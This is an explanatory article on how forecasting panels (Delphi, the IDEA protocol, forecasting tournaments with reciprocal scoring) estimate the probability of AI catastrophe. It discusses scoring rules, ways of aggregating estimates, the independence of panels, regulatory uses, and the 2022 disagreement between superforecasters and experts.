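# Superforecaster and expert panels as independent estimators of AI catastrophic risk

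## What is a forecasting panel, and why ask one to re-estimate AI risk?

A forecasting panel is a group of people who follow a fixed procedure to give probabilities for a set list of questions. Economists have long relied on such groups. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected expectations of US inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have asked panels about catastrophes, including ones that artificial intelligence might cause by helping someone build a weapon, by carrying out cyberattacks or by escaping its operators' control. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has run many of these panels and usually defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Other organisations run them too. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*,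 Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in AI technology and policy to find out which measures would most lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The companies that build the most capable AI models already judge how dangerous those models are, and nobody else knows the systems as well. But they have a financial interest in the result, since a high risk estimate can delay a product. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points to "strong commercial and geopolitical incentives" for developers to present their risks conservatively, which in context means as low. This doesn't mean that any particular estimate is too low, and a company might even gain from sounding alarmed if alarm makes its product look powerful. But a reader who sees only the estimate can't tell whether these incentives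 have skewed it.

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale at issue, so there is no historical frequency to check a developer's estimate against, and as Jackson and colleagues observe, waiting for the outcomes that would validate a risk model defeats the purpose of having one. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the risks of the most advanced AI, adds that many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been seriously imagined, so even the list of events to worry about is incomplete. This affects panels as much as developers, because a panel can only estimate the probability of scenarios that somebody thought to write down.

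### What a panel adds, and what it can't

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "probability". A frequentist probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, while a Bayesian probability is how strongly someone believes it will happen, revised as evidence comes in. A panel produces Bayesian probabilities. These are subjective but not arbitrary, because forecasters have to give reasons for them, which other people can challenge.

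Formal models still require judgement. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on more dangerous strains of influenza would start a pandemic, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the other by Ron Fouchier. Both used the same simple model, which combines the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus with the chance that biosecurity then fails, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Fouchier ran such experiments, and Lipsitch campaigned to curb them. An outside group would not have known the true figure either, but it could have examined each input and recorded which ones it found believable and why.

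A panel can be worth asking about AI risk because its members have less to gain from a particular answer than the developer does. They can write down their reasons, so a reader who disagrees can find the step where the disagreement starts. A panel's estimates also show the spread of opinion, whereas a company's report usually gives a single view. A median of 0.5% from thirty people means something quite different if their estimates run from 0.3% to 0.8% than if they run from 0.01% to 10%.

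Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people who debate AI policy in legislatures and workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. A published set of probabilities gives everyone a baseline to compare their own level of worry with, even if every forecaster is wrong. Karger conceded that a policymaker will find it much harder to act on a "black box number" from a group of strangers than on an analyst's account of the mechanism, so the forecasters' written reasons matter at least as much as their median estimate.

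No panel can supply a historical frequency for an event that has never happened. Thirty forecasters can offer only opinions about it, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that teams in the expert tournaments they propose may converge because they share a misconception.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

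Panels on AI risk draw on superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of very accurate forecasts. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament funded by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on questions such as whether a given leader would lose office by a given date. After each year the organisers ranked the volunteers by accuracy and named roughly the top 2% superforecasters. One good year might be luck, but most of these people kept scoring well in later years, which is better evidence of skill.

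People earn the label "superforecaster" by forecasting well on questions, mostly about world affairs, that resolve within months or a year or two. Nobody has earned it, or could have earned it, by forecasting catastrophes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the project showed ordinary people could match experts, or perhaps beat them, "in some domains".

Domain experts specialise in the subject of the forecast, such as AI, virology or computer security. They know things that a generalist would need weeks to learn, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe rated expert judgement as the most valid available. But they are scarce, and people who know both a field like virology and the state of AI are scarcer still. The participants thought superforecasters might partly fill the gap, but left open whether a generalist can usefully estimate something as technical as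 the chance that a language model gives an attacker real help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

### How to score a forecaster

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

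The Brier score captures both qualities in one number. For a question with two possible answers, take the probability *f* that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct, and compute 2 × (1 − *f*)². Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For a forecaster who says there is an 80% chance of rain:

- it rains, and the score is 2 × (1 − 0.8)² = 0.08;
- it stays dry, and the score is 2 × (1 − 0.2)² = 1.28.

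Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 every time. The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.60 by saying 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

All of this works well for rain and elections, but badly for an event with a chance of around 0.1%, and disputes about AI catastrophe often involve probabilities of that size. If one forecaster gives an event 0.1%, another gives it 0.3%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000002 and 0.000018. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.000016. By comparison, saying 71% instead of 70% about an ordinary event that then occurs improves a score by about 0.012, more than 700 times as much. Ordinary questions therefore determine the ranking almost entirely on any mixed list, and a forecaster whose probabilities for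 disasters are three times too high or too low can still rank first.

Scoring the rare events separately would require many cases. With 1,000 comparable cases, a true rate of 0.1% should produce one event and a true rate of 0.3% should produce three. Luck easily blurs counts that small. At the higher rate there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no events, and at the lower rate there is about a 26% chance of seeing two or more. With 5,000 cases, the expected counts are five and fifteen. A rule that picks the higher rate at ten or more events, and the lower rate otherwise, would be wrong about 3% of the time if the lower rate is true and about 7% of the time if the higher one is. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% with any confidence therefore takes thousands of comparable cases, and there are none for AI catastrophe.

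Karger and colleagues recommend a different rule for such questions, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of *f*. It separates small probabilities more sharply. If the rare event happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores −6.9 and one who said 0.3% scores −5.8, while anyone who called it impossible scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. This seems to improve forecasters' incentives, but it doesn't fix the shortage of cases, because the scores differ this much only when the rare event happens.

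Karger and colleagues also point to long-standing psychological research which found that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise ignore them. Asking about a catastrophe may therefore inflate the answer. Two years after that paper, Karger still told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that FRI's figures might be too high or too low. A superforecaster's record is some evidence of careful thinking and a habit of changing their mind, but it doesn't test the estimates of catastrophic risk that a regulator would want to use.

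### Independent of what?

People who call for an "independent" estimate of AI risk may mean any of three things, and a panel can easily be independent in one sense but not the others.

Most rules about auditors concern money they receive from the developer. Jackson and colleagues report a view from their workshop that an organisation that has sold services to a developer should not later audit it. Payment need not disqualify an auditor, since companies pay their accountants too, but a stake in the outcome does. A panel on AI faces this problem when recruiting, because some of the people who know most about the largest models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to.

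A panel whose judgement is independent may still depend on the developer for its evidence. If academics with no ties to the industry read only the developer's own test results, they will miss any dangerous ability that the tests missed. Independent evidence requires someone outside the company to test the system, and the company has to give them access. But a panel that refuses all of the developer's evidence will know very little about the system. It seems better to use both kinds of evidence and label each clearly.

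Seeing the developer's own risk estimate can skew the panel's, because people drift towards a figure they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Panellists who learn that the company put the risk at 0.1% may say 0.2% when they would otherwise have said 2%, and their apparent agreement with the company would mean little. Collecting the panel's estimates before showing it the company's prevents this and takes little effort. Panellists can also influence one another, so Karger and colleagues want each member's judgement and reasons recorded before the group discussion starts.

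A forecasting team inside an AI company could be largely independent in its evidence and its estimate, but not at all independent financially. The academics in the example would be independent only financially if they also saw the company's figure first. Whoever commissions a panel should state which kinds of independence it has.

### Who would use the estimate

The obvious users of a panel's estimates are regulators, auditors and the developer, and *Dark Speculation* adds insurers that have to price catastrophic losses. Jackson and colleagues describe an arrangement, favoured by some of their participants, in which the developer produces the first risk model and outsiders check it, challenge it or extend it with their own information. In that arrangement, a panel would be one of the outsiders.

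Some current rules already call for AI companies to estimate risk. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Measure 3.4 of the Code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, commits signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale risk that the most capable models pose. But the estimate may be in words, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely", so a company can comply without giving a percentage that an outside panel could dispute. The Code mentions expert panels as one way to gather background information, and it lets companies use aggregate forecasts when they estimate how soon a model will reach the next tier of risk. It also gives independent evaluators access to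 models already on the market, in most cases including the version with the fewest safeguards, which would help with the problem of evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte and five original cosponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act in the United States on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to requiring a forecast. It would have regulators weigh the "probability and magnitude" of a model's benefits against those of its catastrophic risks, and large developers would have to explain how they use a third party to assess the risk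 that a model will exceed the company's own danger thresholds. The bill, which remains a proposal, would also bar developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer could pay for the audit. OpenAI has also urged Congress to pass mandatory rules, including independent assessment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

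Existing panel results may not fit such a law because the two define catastrophe differently. The bill defines it as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. FRI usually sets the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A panel's estimate of 0.1% for the larger event implies at least a 0.1% chance of the smaller one, but a regulator can't tell from it how much higher that chance is.

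## How do the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and forecasting tournaments work?

Panels on AI risk generally follow the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol or the rules of a forecasting tournament, and some combine parts of more than one. In all three, panellists make private estimates, learn what the others think, and then estimate again. They learn this from an anonymous summary in a Delphi study, from discussion under the IDEA protocol, and from debate between teams competing for prizes in a tournament.

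### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, devised Delphi in the early 1950s because they distrusted committees. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, complains that whoever talks most sways a committee, though talkative people are not noticeably better informed. Much of the talk also serves the interests of the members and not the problem, and people give way to a majority. Delphi replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains it with a question about the world's population in 2000:

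1. Each panellist privately estimates the population and rates their own competence on the question from 1 (the most competent) to 4. The organisers work out the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers.
2. Panellists see those two figures, revise their estimates if they want to, and write down their reasons.
3. They see the new median and range, with a summary of the reasons for high estimates (medical advances, say) and low ones (better birth control). They say which arguments they find unconvincing and why.
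4. They see a summary of the criticisms and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

Nobody learns who said what, so a junior panellist can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can back down without embarrassment.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's first trial, run about ten years before publication. By Brown's account, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, with interviews after the first and third. The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest fell from about 100 to about three. Yet the experts had chosen quite different industries to bomb, and agreed only on steel. The members of an AI panel could likewise all settle near 1% while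 half of them think of engineered viruses and the other half of power grids. Readers could see this difference in the written reasons but not in the median.

The RAND studies mostly fixed the number of rounds in advance, usually at four. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual practice now as continuing until the estimates converge. *(Ψ) PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula) gives an example of a formal rule for stopping, though its panellists are AI models. The rule requires at least two rounds and then checks two statistics. Kendall's W measures whether panellists rank the items in the same order, and the intraclass correlation measures whether they give similar values.

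Feedback tends to produce agreement whether or not anyone has learned anything, so agreement is a poor reason to stop. Some versions of Delphi add to the pressure to agree. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes one in which the organisers invite people outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers. Someone who says 5% when most of the panel says 0.1% therefore has to write a justification, unless they move their estimate closer to the others. On a rare event, that person may be the only one who has noticed something relevant. It seems safer to end the process once the estimates stop changing, even if they are still far apart.

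Experiments on accuracy give Delphi modest support. Brown reports a 1964 test in which RAND staff answered almanac questions. One group filled in four questionnaires with feedback, and a control group filled in two without it. Feedback brought closer agreement, but in the second round the feedback group was no more accurate than the control group. Both groups converged, so some of the convergence must come from asking people to think again.

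Dalkey's larger series of experiments in 1968 gave better results for Delphi. He and his team asked university students about 350 questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the group median improved more often than it got worse, though the gains were small. He also compared Delphi with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by each method, and the Delphi median was closer to the truth than the discussion consensus on 13 of the 20. Tossing a coin 20 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

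Robert Campbell's experiment, which both RAND authors cite, had a clearer result. Students in two business-forecasting seminars predicted 16 economic indicators for early 1966. Those using Delphi were more accurate on 13 indicators, and those using ordinary methods were more accurate on 2. Luck alone would rarely produce that split. However, economic indicators move together, so the 15 results amount to fewer than 15 independent tests.

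Dalkey also found that a group's error grew with the spread of its answers, so the spread is worth reporting. But the errors were larger than they would have been if the students' answers had scattered randomly around the right one. The excess was bias, and adding panellists or rounds will not necessarily remove a bias that panellists share.

*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" that might have some value as an informal exercise. That seems too harsh when Delphi is compared with committees, since experiments mostly favour it over open discussion. But the main experiments used students and questions with known numerical answers, so they are weak evidence of how well experts estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

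### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modified Delphi and follows a 2018 guide by Victoria Hemming and colleagues. The main change is that panellists talk to each other, but only between two rounds of private estimates.

In the investigation stage, panellists read the evidence and answer each question alone. For a quantity such as the number of attacks in a year, each gives, in order, a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. They give the best guess after the two extremes because people who start with it tend to set too narrow a range around it.

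Since one panellist may be 60% confident in a range and another 90%, the organisers rescale the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose a panellist gives a lowest value of 2, a highest of 10 and a best guess of 5, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. A common way to rescale the range to 90% is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 5 − 3 × 1.5 = 0.5 and the upper limit becomes 5 + 5 × 1.5 = 12.5.

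This stretching works badly for probabilities close to zero. If the lowest value is 0.01%, the best guess is 0.1% and the confidence is 50%, stretching by 1.8 gives a lower limit of about −0.06%, which is impossible. The same stretch on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.0016%. Anyone using IDEA for rare events should choose the scale before the estimates come in, because the choice affects the published range.

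Next, a facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the panel discusses them without having to reach a consensus. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that some panellists have missed and to check that they are all answering the same question. For example, the question may be how likely an attacker is to succeed with an AI system's help. One panellist may consider a single attempt and say 1%, while another may consider the chance of at least one success in a year with 50 independent attempts and say 40%. These answers are consistent, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.40, but their average wouldn't be a meaningful estimate of either probability.

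Lorenz and Fritz found this kind of confusion when they had AI models repeat a published expert study of ransomware. The models' answers to one question differed persistently from the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question's assumptions, and clearer instructions produced consistent estimates.

After the discussion, panellists privately estimate again and the organisers combine the results by a formula. The simplest formulas take the average best guess and the average lower and upper limits. Murray and colleagues break a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. They turn each expert's range for each part into a probability distribution, then draw random values from these distributions many times to estimate the total risk. Their experts therefore mostly judge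 small, concrete quantities, which are easier to discuss than the chance of a disaster.

One of Dalkey's experiments resembles IDEA. A group of 23 people answered 20 almanac questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. Then they talked in groups of two or three and gave a third, private answer. The statistical feedback improved the group median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8, so it helped very little overall. But IDEA uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and this experiment gave little opportunity for either, because almanac questions are hard to misunderstand and the participants had only general knowledge to share.

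### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament adds competition. In tournaments designed for catastrophic risks, the organisers give prizes for accuracy and sometimes for persuading other people. Participants first forecast alone and write down their reasons, then join teams, discuss the questions and revise. Teams exchange arguments with other teams, often ones with a different background, and everyone makes a final forecast. The main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that its specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion.

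Rewarding persuasion could easily encourage demagogues. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 proposal for such tournaments, reward an argument only if it moves readers towards the truth. For each reader the score is

(*p*₁ − *y*)² − (*p*₂ − *y*)²

where *p*₁ is the reader's probability before seeing the argument, *p*₂ is the probability afterwards, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The argument's score is the average over all readers. If an argument moves someone from 30% to 50% and the event happens, it earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, it earns 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16.

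Like the Brier score, this rule barely penalises mistakes about rare events, so tournaments need ordinary, short-term questions that bear on the catastrophe, and finding them is hard. Karger and colleagues propose a measure of how useful a short-term event *A* would be for judging a later event *X*, which they call the evidence ratio:

|mean P(*X* given *A*) − mean P(*X* given not *A*)| ÷ (ε + average spread)

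The means are averages across forecasters, the spread is the average of the standard deviations of their answers on the two sides, and ε is a constant in the denominator. A question is good if forecasters give very different forecasts depending on its answer, and agree with each other on the forecast in each case. In one of the paper's illustrations, forecasters put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI passes a demanding programming test by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. With a spread of 10 percentage points on each side, the ratio would be about 3.5. It would be zero for a baseball result, which leaves the growth forecast at 15% either way. The ratio measures only what forecasters believe about the connection, and they could all be wrong about which early signs matter.

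Prediction markets, where people bet instead of stating probabilities, also reward accuracy. Karger and colleagues prefer stated probabilities for this purpose, partly because 2017 research led by Pavel Atanasov, one of those colleagues, found that these tend to beat markets on questions lasting months or years.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers cannot check a forecast about 2070 in time to pay forecasters for accuracy next month. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest paying them for a prediction that can be checked straight away. They divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The method can also be used for questions that can never be resolved, such as how many people a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

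One objection is that this method rewards forecasters for guessing the consensus, which may be lazy or wrong. Karger and colleagues consider three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can be stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same figure, only 500 million can win the prize.

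The organisers therefore recruit people known for taking accuracy seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. This addresses the worry about laziness reasonably well, but it does much less about shared misconceptions, because teams that all held the same misconception would still win the prize.

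A small model shows where the incentive to be honest comes from. Karger and colleagues assume that a forecaster who submits *f* suffers a loss of

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)²

plus the cost of her effort. Here θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. In the model each person's research gives an independent, unbiased reading of the truth, and nobody has anything else to go on. Her best guess about the others is therefore the same as her own estimate, and she should simply report it.

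That changes if everyone has also read the same published figure. Suppose this figure and her own research deserve equal weight, and the prize matters to her four times as much as the truth. She expects the others to give weight to the published figure, so she gives it more weight too, and they reason the same way about her. As a result, each of them gives their own research a weight of one-sixth instead of one-half. If only the prize mattered, everyone would repeat the published figure. A tournament that uses reciprocal scoring should therefore be especially careful about showing forecasters earlier estimates.

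Private information causes a similar problem, since a forecaster who has read an obscure article gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most of the relevant information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument is reasonable for public information but fails for a confidential test result that an AI company has shown to only one team, because the other team has no chance of finding it. Unless both teams see such evidence, forecasters who use it will score worse.

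Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers. The paper's remedies include keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions and using more than two teams. It also suggests requiring visible contributions and having outside judges rate the written reasons, to discourage slacking.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions with checkable answers. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. The prizes went to the people closest to the real outcomes in the first group, to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts in the second, and to people picked by lot in the third. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 in the first group,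 −0.52 in the second and −0.34 in the third. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did better than the second (−0.61 against −0.51), and the difference was statistically significant.

So reciprocal scoring reduced accuracy little or not at all over about four weeks. But the people it scored were trying to match superforecasters whose own prizes depended on what really happened. The experiment didn't test what would happen on a question about 2070, where each group would only be guessing what the other would say and neither would be rewarded for getting the facts right.

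In a second study, the same researchers had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predict each other's estimates of US Covid deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams converged, and the paper argues that their recommendations hold up in hindsight. That is encouraging, though nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the country never adopted. As a useful precaution, the 2022 proposal has forecasters give both their own estimate and a prediction of the other team's for each long-range question.

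### Weighting panellists by test questions

Delphi and IDEA usually give every panellist equal weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method that gives more weight to panellists who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. Panellists first answer test questions from the same field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

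A well-calibrated panellist's 90% ranges should miss the truth on about two of 20 test questions. If they miss it on eight, the panellist is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated panellist would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 such tests. Cooke's calibration score is a similar probability, but it also takes account of whether the truth falls above or below the panellist's middle value. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, because a very wide range will almost always contain the truth. A panellist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone below a set level of calibration gets no weight.

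Suppose three panellists have these scores and then estimate the chance of some accident:

| Panellist | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 75% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25% | 2% |
| C | 0.0004 | 3.0 | below the cut-off | 0% | 10% |

The weighted average is 0.65%, while an equal-weight average would be about 4.1%. C's estimate gets no weight because C's ranges were precise but unreliable.

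This is attractive if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question. Someone could test a panel on AI risk by asking how often a new model completes particular hacking tasks, using unpublished results. But judging what a model can do is a different skill from judging whether a terrorist group will try to use it, and no test question about an AI catastrophe has a known answer.

Short tests are also noisy. When Dalkey scored students on 20 almanac questions, the correlation between their accuracy on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions was only about 0.4 to 0.6. He concluded that people do differ in ability but that chance hides much of the difference. Dalkey measured distance from the truth rather than Cooke's score, but small samples make both measures less reliable. A panel that uses performance weights should also publish the equal-weight result.

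### Combining five estimates

Even with equal weights, someone has to choose a formula for combining the estimates. Suppose five panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of these estimates divided by five, the median is the middle one, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product.

| Rule | All five | Without the 10% panellist | With 0.0001% in place of 0.01% |
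|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 0.40% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.14% |

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is nearly seven times their geometric mean. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the expected number of deaths is about 19 million using the arithmetic mean and about 3 million using the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one panellist may be right and you can't tell which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 2.3%. But one person's estimate accounts for 86% of that figure, so a single panellist who is confused, or who wants to raise the alarm, can largely determine the result. Some panels use the arithmetic mean without noticing, because a simulation that draws equally often from each expert's distribution for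 a probability averages them in this way.

The median protects against extreme answers by ignoring how extreme they are. The panellist who said 10% could have said 90% and the median would still be 0.5%. This helps if extreme answers are usually mistakes, but it is a serious fault if the outlier knows something. Dalkey notes that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's estimates, though this is a weak guarantee when they range from 0.01% to 10%. Lorenz and Fritz use the median when estimates are skewed and the mean for other single values.

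The geometric mean treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as errors of the same size. Dalkey found that first answers to almanac questions were roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve, and he took this as a sign that people were thinking in ratios. But those questions were about quantities such as numbers of telephones, and errors in probabilities may not behave the same way. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny answers. If one panellist changes an answer from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the group's figure falls by more than half, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. Some forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which here gives almost the same answer, 0.35%.

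The choice of rule for combining answers matters little when the probabilities are moderate. For answers of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the mean and median are both 50% and the geometric mean is 48%. For rare events, the rules can give very different results because answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more even when all are small. No formula can determine which panellist is right, so a panel should choose its rule before seeing the estimates and publish every individual answer to let readers apply a different rule.

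### How the three procedures compare

None of the experiments above ran Delphi, IDEA and a tournament on the same questions, so they are not a good basis for calling any one method the most accurate. But the methods suit different kinds of evidence and questions. A small group is better for confidential evidence, such as a developer's unpublished safety tests, because all its members can sign the same agreement. A tournament's incentives are less valuable than they look for long-range questions with no prospect of an answer. The sizes in the table are typical but can vary.

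| | Delphi | IDEA | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Written summaries between rounds, with no direct contact | A moderated discussion between two private estimates | Debate within teams, then exchanges between teams |
| Anonymity | Full among panellists | Estimates carry no names, but people usually know who is speaking | Varies; reciprocal scoring needs anonymous teams to prevent collusion |
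| Incentives | Usually none beyond a fee and reputation | Usually none beyond a fee and reputation | Prizes for accuracy, persuasion or predicting the other team |
| Resistance to group pressure | High towards individuals, but the displayed median still pulls people in | Moderate; private second estimates help, but a forceful speaker can sway them | Moderate; first forecasts are private, but teams can drift into agreement |
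| Typical size | About 7 to 30 | About 10 to 20, in smaller groups if necessary | From two dozen to thousands |
| Confidential evidence | Workable if everyone has clearance and the organisers check the summaries | Best suited, since a small group can examine it together | Poorly suited, since many people would see it and reciprocal scoring penalises using what only one team knows |

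## Do superforecasters and domain experts agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe?

They disagreed in 2022, when AI experts in FRI's tournament, the XPT, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century nearly six times as high as superforecasters did. Four months of argument hardly changed either figure. In FRI's 2026 surveys, the two groups nearly agree on how fast AI will improve, and superforecasters are slightly more worried than experts about smaller AI disasters. So the disagreement about catastrophe can't be explained just by superforecasters taking AI less seriously.

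### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them experts and half superforecasters. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other possible causes of a global disaster. FRI offered money for accuracy and persuasive arguments, and used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030.

For a catastrophe FRI used its usual threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so a few surviving villages would not have prevented it. These were the median probabilities for 2100:

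| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the experts' figures for AI from *The Economist*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the totals for all causes. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI.

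In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for nuclear war. Experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction from nuclear war more than seven times as likely, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Some of the gap therefore seems to reflect how readily people assign probability to human extinction from any cause. Experts may also have chosen their subjects because they found them alarming.

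Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, as Bayesian reasoners would. It would be less puzzling, they say, if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

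Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. Teams of about a dozen people, most with anonymous usernames, argued through written comments. One participant recalled that feedback often came more than a week later, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, complained that the organisers had divided the discussion among too many questions (59). In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he would rather have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

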